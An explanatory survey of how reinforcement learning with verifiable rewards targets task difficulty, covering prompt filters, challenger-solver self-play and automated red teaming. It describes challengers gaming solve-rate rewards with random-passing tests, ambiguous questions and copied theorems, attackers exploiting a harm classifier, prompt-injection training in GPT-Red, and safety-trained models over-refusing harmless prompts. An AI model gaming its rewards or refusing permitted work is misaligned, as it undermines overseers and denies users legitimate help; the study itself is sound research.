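Language models learn mathematics and programming in a similar way. The levels are prompts, and a program checks the final answer, so researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model makes G rollouts, or complete attempts, at each prompt. The reward r is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for an incorrect one, and each rollout gets an advantage:

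A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every rollout's reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

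The chance that all G rollouts agree is p^G + (1−p)^G. For eight rollouts:

| Success probability p | Chance that all eight agree |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 5.8% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 99.2% |

A group of two rollouts has mixed results with probability 2p(1−p), twice the learnability score. With eight rollouts, the probability varies much less for middle values of p. A prompt with p = 0.3 gives a mixed group 94% of the time, compared with 99% at p = 0.5. The need for mixed results is therefore a strong reason to avoid prompts the model almost always or almost never solves, but a weak reason to aim for a success rate of one half.

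The size of the update might provide a better reason. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that for several common algorithms the expected improvement from one update is at most p(1−p) times another factor. This upper limit shows that prompts with p near 0 or 1 can't help much, but it doesn't show that prompts with p near one half do help. It also doesn't apply to GRPO, which divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. This division enlarges the advantages when successes or failures are rare, so the squared advantages of eight rollouts add up to 8 whether one rollout is correct or four are. Foster and colleagues note this exception and add that several groups got much better results after removing the division.

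### Filtering prompts by difficulty

Foster and colleagues then tested the idea on models with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. At every training step, the model made eight attempts at each question in a pool four times larger than needed, and trained on the questions with the highest p(1−p). Across five combinations of algorithm and dataset, the model matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps and finished 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points higher. GRPO had the smallest speed-up, as the theory would suggest, although that experiment also used a different model and dataset. In one setting, the extra attempts lengthened each step from 220 seconds to 280, so 2.5 times fewer steps meant about half the training time.

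The method did not always help. With a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, it found plenty of questions with high learnability, but training on them barely improved performance. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy on the training questions approached 95% while accuracy on new ones stayed below 60%. Foster and colleagues also note that a question such as "I just flipped a coin, is it heads or tails?" would get a high learnability score even though the model would learn nothing from it.

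In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested a range of difficulty filters on a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. They measured p from 16 rollouts at each step and replaced rejected prompts until the batch was full. Scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the model scored 20.2 before reinforcement learning.

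| Prompts kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| p above 0 | 24.9 |
| p below 1 | 24.2 |
| p between 0 and 1 | 28.1 |
| p between 0.1 and 0.9 | 28.4 |
| p between 0.2 and 0.8 | 29.8 |
| p between 0.3 and 0.7 | 30.1 |
| p between 0.4 and 0.6 | 29.9 |

(For the fourth row, Bae and colleagues print an average of 27.3, but their five scores average 28.1.)

Narrowing the filter helped until the range was about 0.3 to 0.7. With the narrowest filter, the model matched the best validation result of unfiltered training in fewer than half as many steps, but finding enough prompts took so many extra rollouts that training could take longer overall. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the 0.3–0.7 filter raised the average score from 39.6 to 41.8.

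Small differences in the table may be due to chance. GRPO gets almost no signal from prompts that the model always solves or always fails, so removing either kind should be harmless, yet removing only one kind lowered the score by one or two points. The 1.8-point gain from removing both is about as large as those drops. The gain of nearly four points from the 0.3–0.7 filter is more convincing.

The theory that Bae and colleagues offer for these results has a flaw. They measure how much there is to learn from a prompt by the divergence between the starting model and the best model that training could reach, and derive an exact formula:

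D = ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

Here β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model. The paper then states that D is always at least p(1−p)/2β², which peaks at p = 0.5. But at p = 0.5 and β = 1, D is 0.120, below the claimed minimum of 0.125. The expression is a good approximation only when β is large. With a weaker penalty, the exact value of D peaks at harder prompts, near p = 0.42 when β = 1 and near p = 0.10 when β = 0.1. The experiments therefore support filtering around one half better than this theory does.

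Work from 2026 mostly agrees with the experiments. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) removed prompts with uniform results and divided the rest into easy, medium and hard. Models trained on the easy and medium prompts did better than models trained on everything. Developers have adopted similar filters. *Vela* (2026) kept tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8 over four responses. The developers of *P1-VL* (2026), a model for physics olympiad problems, used 72 rollouts per question, dropped questions with a success rate above 0.7 and lowered that limit as training went on. They also warn that malformed questions, like the maze without a path, can make training unstable or teach the model to exploit the scoring. Some developers don't aim for the middle. Foster and colleagues note that Kimi k1.5's developers sampled questions in proportion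 to 1−p, the worst-case score.

With only four responses, each graded pass or fail, a task with a true success probability of 0.1 gets through a 0.2–0.8 filter about a third of the time. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent difficulty labels are when prompts are labelled again, using a small model and 1,023 mathematics prompts. They labelled a prompt difficult if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. After labelling every prompt twice, they divided the number labelled difficult both times by the number labelled difficult at least once. By their estimate, this overlap is 0.63 with 8 rollouts per prompt and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 takes about 40 rollouts, and reaching 0.90 would take about 242.

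Inaccurate labels may not do much harm in training. Chakma and colleagues compared a filter that removed 5% of the usable training signal with one that removed 28%. The resulting models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, although the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size. A filter makes a new decision each time it sees a prompt, so its mistakes can partly cancel out. Mistakes in a published list of prompts that a model can't learn don't cancel out in this way.

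### Prompts the model never solves

Filters that require at least one success discard hard but solvable prompts along with impossible ones. Chakma and colleagues took 218 prompts that a model had never solved during a training run and later gave a model 128 attempts at each. It solved 116 of them at least once. Eight failures in a row are weak evidence that a prompt is impossible, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all eight 92% of the time.

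A low limit on response length can also make a prompt look impossible. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising the limit for one model from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. Difficulty also depends on the model. When the researchers gave problems that one model didn't always solve to another model, 32% moved between the categories of never, sometimes and always solved. Filters based on a different model's results therefore discard some prompts that the model in training could learn from.

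A model can learn to solve prompts it has only failed, even though those prompts give it no signal of their own. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a model failed in all of 256 attempts. After training, the model could solve some of them, presumably because of what it had learned from other problems. But further training reversed some of these gains, and the model also stopped solving some problems it could solve at the start. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard prompts that produce only failures for many training steps and then suddenly become solvable. While a prompt produces only failures, p(1−p) is zero, so the score can't show whether the model is close to solving it or never will.

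A few successes don't guarantee fast learning. Earlier researchers had identified a set of hard prompts that models sometimes solved but seemed unable to learn. Chakma and colleagues found that models do improve on these prompts, but at roughly a third of the rate for other hard prompts. Part of the reason is that these prompts produce fewer mixed groups, an average of 2.1 per training run compared with 3.1. But 35 of the 156 prompts had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable prompt, and models still improved slowly on them. Models may reach some of the correct answers by poor reasoning, so that rewarding those answers teaches them little, but Chakma and colleagues couldn't test this explanation.

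All this makes it hard to justify permanently filtering out prompts with p = 0, but training doesn't have to spend rollouts on every one of them at every step. *ThinkPrior* (2026) describes a compromise called GRESO, which skips prompts that have repeatedly produced uniform groups but still gives each one some chance of being tried again.

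## Generators rewarded for half success

A filter can only choose among tasks that someone has already collected, and fewer of them stay in the useful range as a model improves. Some developers therefore train a model to write new tasks. This model, the challenger, gets a reward that depends on how often a second model, the solver, succeeds. The challenger learns to write whatever tasks produce the right success rate, and these may not be the intended ones at the edge of the solver's ability.

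### The challenger-solver loop

One round of training usually goes like this:

1. The challenger writes a task, such as a mathematics question or a programming puzzle.
2. A validity check rejects malformed tasks.
3. The solver makes G attempts at the task, often eight or ten.
4. A checker marks each attempt, which gives the solve rate s, the share of attempts that succeed.
5. The challenger gets a reward calculated from s, and training makes it more likely to write tasks like those that earned the most.
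6. The solver trains on the accepted tasks and gets a reward for each correct answer.

In the next round the solver is stronger, so a task that earned a high reward before may now be too easy.

The projects differ mainly in where the correct answers come from. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles and gets the answers by running code. In one type of task, the challenger writes a short program and an input, Python runs the program, and the solver has to predict the output. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model in turn on mathematics questions, and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the challenger a document, asks it for a question whose answer is in the document, and shows the solver only the question.

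SPICE's challenger learned to write harder questions. When Liu and colleagues tested an early solver on questions from later challengers, its success rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they tested later solvers on an early challenger's questions, the success rate rose from 55% to 85%. Given a passage about the scale of the solar system, the challenger at step 50 wrote a question about the Moon's diameter, which was in the passage. At step 480 it wrote one that required the solver to work out the distance to an alien star from the geometry of an eclipse.

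### Four rewards compared

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to software repair. The challenger plants a bug in a real codebase and removes the tests that would catch it. The solver gets the broken code and the removed tests, and has to make the tests pass.

These are the rewards for a valid task:

- **Absolute Zero:** 1−s, or zero if s is 0 or 1.
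- **R-Zero:** 1−2|s−0.5|, with agreement among the solver's answers in place of s.
- **SPICE:** exp(−(v−0.25)²/0.02), where v = s(1−s) is the variance of the results.
- **Self-play SWE-RL:** 1−1.8s, or −0.8 if s is 0 or 1.

With eight attempts, they give the following values.

| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero's formula | SPICE | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.80 |
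| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 | −0.35 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.80 |

R-Zero and SPICE reward a task most when the solver completes it in half of its attempts. The other two reward a task most when the solver completes it only once, so they are closer to the worst-case score with unsolved tasks excluded.

Wei and colleagues also consider the family s^a(1−s)^b, which lets a designer put the peak anywhere. The logarithm of this reward, a ln s + b ln(1−s), has slope a/s − b/(1−s), which is zero at s = a/(a+b), so the reward peaks there. Setting a = b = 1 gives the learnability score, which peaks at one half, and setting a = 1 and b = 4 moves the peak to 0.2.

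### What eight attempts can measure

Absolute Zero's formula seems to push the challenger towards tasks that the solver almost never completes. With few attempts it doesn't, because such tasks usually produce no successes and earn nothing. A task with success probability p earns on average

(1−p) − (1−p)^G,

which peaks at p = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1)). That is 0.26 for eight attempts and 0.06 for 64, so the number of attempts partly determines how hard the tasks become. Self-play SWE-RL's average reward is 1.8 times this expression minus 0.8, so it has exactly the same peak. (Wei and colleagues put it at around 0.2.)

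The learnability score calculated from G attempts averages p(1−p)(1−1/G), so using eight attempts lowers every task's average score by one eighth without changing their order. Chance is a bigger problem, because at p = 0.1 the score's standard deviation is 0.076, almost as large as its average of 0.079. A task with a success probability of 0.3 scores at least as high as a task with a probability of 0.5 in 46% of cases. Absolute Zero's reward is even less stable for hard tasks. At p = 0.1, the reward is zero 43% of the time and 0.88, the highest possible value, 38% of the time.

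Training averages over thousands of tasks, so the challenger can still learn something from a noisy reward. But it learns slowly, and small differences between reward formulas are unlikely to matter much.

### SPICE's comparison of rewards

Liu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with four different challenger rewards. The threshold reward is 1 for any task with mixed results and 0 otherwise. Scores are average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks and four general ones, and the model averaged 35.8 overall before training.

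| Challenger reward | Mathematics | General | Average of all eleven | Overall score as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| R-Zero | 50.0 | 33.9 | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| Threshold | 48.6 | 31.6 | 42.4 | 41.4 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.2 | 30.8 | 41.9 | 40.7 |

The two rewards that peak at one half did best, but the printed overall scores exaggerate SPICE's lead. SPICE's printed score equals its average over all eleven benchmarks, while the printed scores for the other three are lower than their averages. By those averages, SPICE leads R-Zero's reward by about 0.8 points instead of 1.3, a difference that could easily be chance. Its lead of about three points over Absolute Zero's reward is more convincing.

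### R-Zero measures agreement

R-Zero has no answer key. The solver answers each question ten times, and the generator's reward depends on the share of answers that match the most common one. This share equals the solve rate only if the most common answer is correct.

Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the solver answers 8 five times, 12 three times and 10 twice. Agreement is 0.5, so the challenger gets the full reward, although the solver was right only 30% of the time. The solver then trains on this question with 8 as the correct answer. If it had answered 8 every time, agreement would be 1, and R-Zero would discard the question as too easy even though the solver never got it right.

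Huang and colleagues keep only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. They point out that very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or that the majority answer is unreliable, so the filter also removes some bad questions. Without the filter, the average score fell by 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 on general benchmarks.

The filter can't remove confident mistakes, and these seem to accumulate. Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, note that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Huang and colleagues tested solvers of several sizes, and all eventually got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after the third. Training a solver to repeat its own wrong answers is one likely cause.

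Even a correct measure of difficulty would not show what a question teaches. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to use tools, and objects that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is. A confusing question may not require a tool.

### Earning the reward without finding the edge

The challenger can earn a half-success reward with tasks that have little to do with the limits of the solver's ability. An appendix to the Self-play SWE-RL paper describes several ways to do this. Wei and colleagues present them as theoretical strategies and doubt that a challenger would find the best ones unless it understood its own situation.

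If the challenger writes the tests, it can write a test that ignores the solver's code and passes at random with probability p. It can then set p to the value that earns the most reward on average, whatever the solver does. No honest task can earn more on average, because the average reward depends only on the probability of passing.

Requiring tests to give repeatable results doesn't solve this. The challenger can write a test that calculates a pseudo-random number from the text of the submitted code. Running the test again on the same code gives the same result, but different repairs pass or fail unpredictably. If the rules require the original, bug-free code to pass, the challenger can add an exception for that code. If the challenger can't change the tests, it can hide the random failure in the codebase and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that the solver can't find the failure.

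Active learning has the same problem of telling ignorance from randomness, but here a model is rewarded for producing randomness. More attempts don't help, since they only measure the chosen success rate p more accurately.

Ambiguous questions can earn R-Zero's challenger the full reward. For example, the answer to "How many days are there between 1 March and 5 March?" is four by subtraction and three if you count only the days in between. The challenger gets the full reward if the solver gives each answer about half the time. An answer key doesn't remove the incentive, because the solver will still match the key about half the time. Training will favour vague wording if vague questions happen to score well.

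Wei and colleagues use the term "tunnel-vision challenger" for one that relies on a single narrow trick. If the solver finds long multiplication hard, for example, the challenger can keep adding digits until the solver succeeds about half the time. These tasks are valid and at the edge of the solver's ability, but they test only one skill.

Another version joins several tasks and requires the solver to get them all right. If the solver completes each part 80% of the time, a chain of three has a success rate of 51%. When the solver improves to 90% on each part, a chain of seven has a success rate of 48%, and at 99%, a chain of 69 has a success rate of 50%. The generator can therefore keep its reward close to the maximum by making chains longer, without producing any new kinds of task.

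Milder versions of this problem have already appeared in experiments. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the challenger mostly made one-line changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Training improved when they told it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes recorded in the project's history. R-Zero penalizes the challenger for writing many similar questions in one batch. Without that penalty, the solver's average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8, close to the 45.0 it reached with an untrained challenger.

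Wei and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't train a challenger long enough to exploit the rules fully, unlike in chess or Go, where developers want the strongest play. They also recommend basing the tasks on large, varied collections of real code or documents and keeping the challenger close to its original instructions.

### A reward that hardly helped

Wei and colleagues also tested whether including the solve rate in the challenger's reward helped. Self-play SWE-RL as a whole raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and by 7.8 points on a harder set. It also beat training on bugs described by people. For comparison, they replaced the challenger's reward with a plain validity check, which gave 1 for a working, reproducible bug and −1 for anything else. The version with solve rates did only slightly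 better, an advantage they call largely negligible.

They suggest that solve rates are a weak and noisy signal. The challenger learns very little from a single number about why a bug was hard, and eight attempts are too few to distinguish tasks reliably. On Absolute Zero's scale, any task with a solve rate p between 0.15 and 0.4 earns at least 88% of the highest average reward. The averages therefore differ by at most 0.07, while chance alone moves the reward for one task by about 0.25. They argue that, for the solver, tasks that are too easy or too hard waste computation but do no harm.

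One ablation can't show that difficulty never matters. Measurement noise on SWE-bench Verified was about two points, so a small benefit from rewarding difficulty could have gone unnoticed. The challenger also shared its parameters with the solver, so the bugs it created could change as the solver improved, even without that reward.

Other results are mixed. *CompassPlay* (September 2026) reports that Absolute Zero's reward raised average coding accuracy to 56.9%, from 55.0% when only the solver was trained, but mathematics accuracy was 47.7% with the reward and 48.0% without it. The solver-only figures come from a single run. In R-Zero, a trained challenger improved the final mathematics average by 1.5 to 4.9 points over an untrained one, depending on the model. Part of that gain must come from the penalty for repetition.

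Together, these experiments give developers good reason to train on fresh, valid and varied tasks, but much less reason to reward a challenger for hitting a particular success rate.

### Repairs tried in 2026

Selvendran and Zhang added a reward for disagreement between three solvers. The solvers were a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model run at two temperatures and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each solver answered ten times and submitted its most common answer. The extra reward was the entropy of the three submitted answers, scaled to be 0 if all agreed, 0.58 if one differed and 1 if all differed.

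Rewarding disagreement between solvers can expose some confident mistakes. If the Qwen solver always answers 8 to a question and the Llama solver always answers 12, R-Zero's reward computed from the Qwen solver alone is zero, but the disagreement reward is 0.58. The disagreement reward won't expose mistakes that all the solvers share, and an ambiguous question can also make them disagree.

Average accuracy on three sets of competition math problems rose from 44.35% to 45.69%, while accuracy on easier school problems fell by 0.6 points. The method used about three times as much GPU time. Selvendran and Zhang compared a solver from R-Zero's first round with one that came after an extra round of challenger training, so the extra round may explain part of the gain. They didn't test whether the method prevents the decline over later rounds.

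*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) keeps R-Zero's reward but gives the challenger a list of the solver's recurring errors. A separate model compares a failed solution with one that reached the majority answer and records where they first differ. In one case, the solver had to find x when log₂(x−1) + log₂(x−5) = 3. It found two candidates but did not check that x was greater than 5. The challenger then wrote other questions that required the same kind of check.

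They also changed the filter so that the solver trains on a question only if the most common answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. This removes questions whose votes split evenly between two answers, the kind R-Zero rewards most. The challenger can still earn the full reward for writing such a question, but the solver no longer learns from it.

On an 8-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero. Without the two changes, the accuracy of the majority answers fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth. On the same fifth-round questions, accuracy was 72% with the list of errors and 75% with both the list and the new filter. The solver still got worse after the fifth round, so the method only delayed the decline. It also relied on outside help, including the separate diagnosing model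 and 600 labelled questions for choosing settings and the best checkpoint.

In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn practical planning problems into mathematics. The challenger writes a problem in words, such as finding the cheapest diet that provides enough protein, along with its equations. Standard optimisation software then solves the equations, so the answer doesn't depend on a vote.

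Their challenger earns more for problems whose constraints interact and less for problems with duplicated parts. The method also limits how many stored problems can share a type and size. It still uses solve rates, but only after the challenger has written the problems. It discards problems that the solver always or never solves, and uses those solved 25% to 75% of the time to set the structure that the challenger should aim for next.

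The structural reward beat a reward based on solve rates on all six benchmarks. On the benchmark that was hardest for the solve-rate version, the scores were 58.6% and 29.7%. The two versions also used different training algorithms, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. In a fairer comparison, the average score across the six benchmarks was 81.6% with the structural reward, 76.7% with a simple pass-or-fail reward and 75.1% with an untrained challenger. The pass-or-fail reward gave about a quarter of the structural reward's gain over the untrained challenger. In Self-play SWE-RL, by contrast, a plain validity check did nearly as well as the full reward.

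External software only guarantees an answer to the equations. If the description in words leaves out a constraint, a solver that reads it correctly will be marked wrong, and the problem will look hard. Other projects check the wording too. In *SAGE* (2026), a critic model scores each question for clarity and relevance, and the challenger's reward includes that score. *WIST* (2026) keeps a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, but bases questions on web documents and penalises questions that fail a rule-based check.

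**Rewarding useful practice.** *CompassPlay* objects that two tasks with the same solve rate can differ in how much they teach the solver. Its reward compares two directions of change in the solver's parameters: the one that would make a correct solution to the new task more likely, and the one that would do the same for a set of reference problems. The closer the directions, the higher the reward. This reward beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs, but the mathematics scores varied between runs by about as much as the gain.

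The challenger soon learned to exploit this reward as well. In a theorem-proving experiment, it could see its reference theorem, and by iteration 75 it was copying that theorem in 96% of eligible tasks, often changing only the names. With a reward based on solve rates, copying had fallen below 1% by iteration 40. *CompassPlay* reduced the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty.

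### Writing test items instead of training tasks

Programs that write evaluation questions have similar problems. Some of the failures found with ProEval, the Google DeepMind method, came from questions with no valid answer. A bad question in training wastes some computation or teaches the model one mistake, but in a test it counts as a failure of the model.

ProEval doesn't train its generator, which removes one incentive to exploit the score. But picking the best-scoring items from a large pool has a similar effect. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions with a success probability of 0.1 and 50 with a success probability of 0.5. A tester runs each question eight times and keeps those with three, four or five successes. On average, the tester keeps 38 of the harder questions and 36 of the others, so just over half of the kept questions are ones the model fails 90% of the time. Running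 the kept questions again and using only the new results gives an unbiased estimate of each success rate.

Testers can also try the questions on several models of different strength. If success on a question depends only on chance, all the models succeed at the same rate, so the question's discrimination in an item response model is zero. An ambiguous question will often give similar results, though strong models may agree on one reading. Comparing the models this way is better than rewarding disagreement among them, because it shows whether stronger models do better.

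Checks on difficulty and discrimination don't catch a generator that relies on one narrow trick. A test made entirely of multiplication questions with longer and longer numbers would pass every such check, because these questions separate strong models from weak ones very well. The tester has to decide in advance which kinds of task the test should cover, and count how many of them the generator has written questions for.

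## Red teaming

In red teaming, people or programs try to provoke unwanted behaviour so that developers can fix it before anyone exploits it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the Prussian army's tabletop war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy.

The usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of attempts that work, so for a single input it is 1−p. Researchers also use the term for the share of harmful requests on which at least one of several attempts works, which can be much higher. In *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a small open model faced ten attack strategies per request. About 51% of the strategies worked, but at least one worked on 95% of the requests.

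Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teams should ask what developers did or failed to do that could cause trouble in real use, rather than compete to break a system as often as possible. This includes decisions made long before anyone trained a model. A red team working this way isn't looking for p = 0.5, because a disastrous failure matters even if it occurs only once in fifty attempts (p = 0.98). The team may also find that a small change of wording turns a reliable refusal into reliable compliance. The failure boundary then lies between the two wordings, although p isn't near 0.5 for either.

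### One reward for each successful attack

The usual automated method trains one language model, the attacker, to write prompts for another, the target. The attacker gets a reward whenever the target misbehaves, so training pushes 1−p as high as possible. This is a worst-case search, and the attacker tends to end up repeating a few tactics. The hundredth copy of a working attack gets the same reward as the first, so an attacker with one reliable attack gets no extra reward for finding another. A reward of p(1−p) would have the same flaw, since every copy of a prompt that works half the time would get the maximum reward.

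In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the collapse and tried to prevent it. They gave the attacker a varied list of goals and let it make several attempts at each. Its reward was the product of four scores: whether the attack worked, how closely it resembled an example for the assigned goal, how much its style differed from earlier attempts, and how short it was. Multiplying the scores keeps a high one from making up for a very low one. In the table, a diversity of 0 means all the attacks are alike.

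| Attacker | Attack success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Penalty for resembling earlier batches | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Full method | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method had a somewhat lower success rate but much more variety. The success column overstates how well the attacks worked, because it counts any response that a general classifier of harmful content flagged. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether responses met the attacker's assigned goal, the success rate of their multi-step attackers was only 3%. The attackers had largely elicited whatever the classifier would flag, regardless of their goals.

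Diversity rewards can also make training unstable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that with such a reward, some training runs produced more varied attacks and more success on unfamiliar goals, but others collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

### Attackers and defenders trained together

An attacker collapses onto a few attacks more easily when its target never changes, because an attack that works once keeps working for the rest of training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares an attacker trained against a fixed defender with one whose defender trained alongside it, sorting their attacks into 35 tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of attacks against the fixed defender, while none exceeded 30% when the defender was also learning.

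Training against a learning attacker also helped the defender. A 14-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses to 74% of one set of adversarial harmful prompts before this training, 51% after training on a fixed collection of attacks, and 37% after training against a learning attacker.

OpenAI did this on a much larger scale in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models. It mainly learned prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. One round of training goes like this:

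1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a harmful goal.
2. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and submits one attack.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that change things a real attacker couldn't control. These earn nothing.
4. The defender works on the task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker gets a reward if it achieved the goal. The defender gets one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
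6. Training updates both models.

Training against a single defender often led to the same collapse onto a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses, so that the attacker had to study each one. In an early run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

In scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human competitors had. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red's success rate against that model in the same scenarios was below 4%. For another test, the team measured how often each attack worked over repeated trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This worst-case split made the test harder than the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks on this and other held-out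 tests, with a best result of 89%.

### Intermediate rates without a reward for them

GPT-Red's success rate moves up and down during training, because the defender learns to resist one approach and GPT-Red then finds another. Wallace and colleagues see this as a useful curriculum for both models. The difficulty rises because the opponent improves, and GPT-Red gets no reward for aiming at a 50% success rate. In challenger-solver training, by contrast, a formula sets the difficulty the challenger should aim for.

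A simple model shows when the rate will stay near the middle. Let x be the log-odds of a safe response, so that p = σ(x). A small change in x changes p by p(1−p) times as much. If each side changes x in proportion to the effect on its own reward, the defender raises x by βp(1−p) per step and the attacker lowers it by αp(1−p), where α and β are their learning speeds. The net change is

Δx = (β − α)p(1−p).

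Both sides learn fastest at p = 0.5, but p doesn't tend towards that value. If the two learn equally fast, p stays where it is. Otherwise it shifts in favour of the side that learns faster, slowing as it nears 0 or 1. A new kind of attack can move it back towards the middle, as seems to have happened repeatedly in OpenAI's runs.

In theory, training should end with attacks that never work. Liu and colleagues prove that if neither the attacker nor the defender could do better by changing its behaviour, the defender would respond safely to every prompt, as judged by the model that scores the responses. This is because the defender can always refuse and score zero. If any prompt led to a score below zero, the attacker would use it and the defender would do better to refuse. Real training doesn't reach this point, but the result implies that an intermediate success rate is a stage of training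 rather than its goal.

Training may also skip the stage where attacks succeed about half the time. Yu and colleagues trained attackers and defenders together and found that each round's attacker succeeded only 1.56% to 3.44% of the time against the defender from the same round. On another set of 600 harmful requests, the final attacker succeeded 5.3% of the time against its own defender but averaged 67.7% against four models it had never trained on. Against its own defender, its p(1−p) score would have been only about a fifth of the maximum, so a tester relying on that score would have undervalued attacks that worked very well on other models.

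Training both sides doesn't reliably prevent collapse either. The attacker from an earlier co-training method averaged 44% against the same four models midway through training but 14% at the end, below the untrained attacker's 33%. Yu and colleagues added a bonus for attacks in neglected parts of a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles. In the last 15 training steps, their attacker used 106 of the 120 cells, compared with 55 for the earlier method. But its attacks were still unevenly spread. Their entropy was equivalent to using about 32 cells equally often, compared with 29 for the earlier method.

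An attacker must sometimes succeed in order to learn, just as a model training on mathematics problems must. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore train the attacker on a series of increasingly strong targets, and move to a new one only if the attacker already has some success against it. They still reward the attacker for success. They choose the strongest target against which its success rate is above zero, rather than aiming for a rate of one half.

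### The refusal boundary

A model can avoid every harmful response by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues tested a safety-training method that had almost eliminated harmful responses from a Llama model, but the model's rate of answering harmless prompts had fallen from 92.4% to 0.4%. To prevent this in their own method, they also reward the attacker when it makes the defender refuse a harmless request.

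A model can therefore err on either side of the refusal boundary, by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. Testers can check for both errors with pairs of prompts on the same subject, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, built such pairs for political persuasion. They intended the model to refuse requests for manipulation or propaganda but answer factual questions about the same political topics.

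Training an 8-billion-parameter model only to refuse harmful political prompts made it refuse far too broadly. Unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but refusals of safe prompts on another benchmark rose from 2% to 74%. In a separate comparison, the team added about 5,000 harmless prompts from the pairs to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs.

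| Result on the new pairs | Without the harmless prompts | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 32.94% | 4.16% |
| Harmful prompts refused | 91.88% | 87.72% |

After the training, the model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones. That looks like a good trade for political persuasion, but it could be a terrible one for requests about biological weapons. The average error across harmless and harmful prompts fell from 20.5% to 8.2%, which suggests that the training made the model better at telling them apart as well as less cautious. The evidence comes from one topic and mainly one model.

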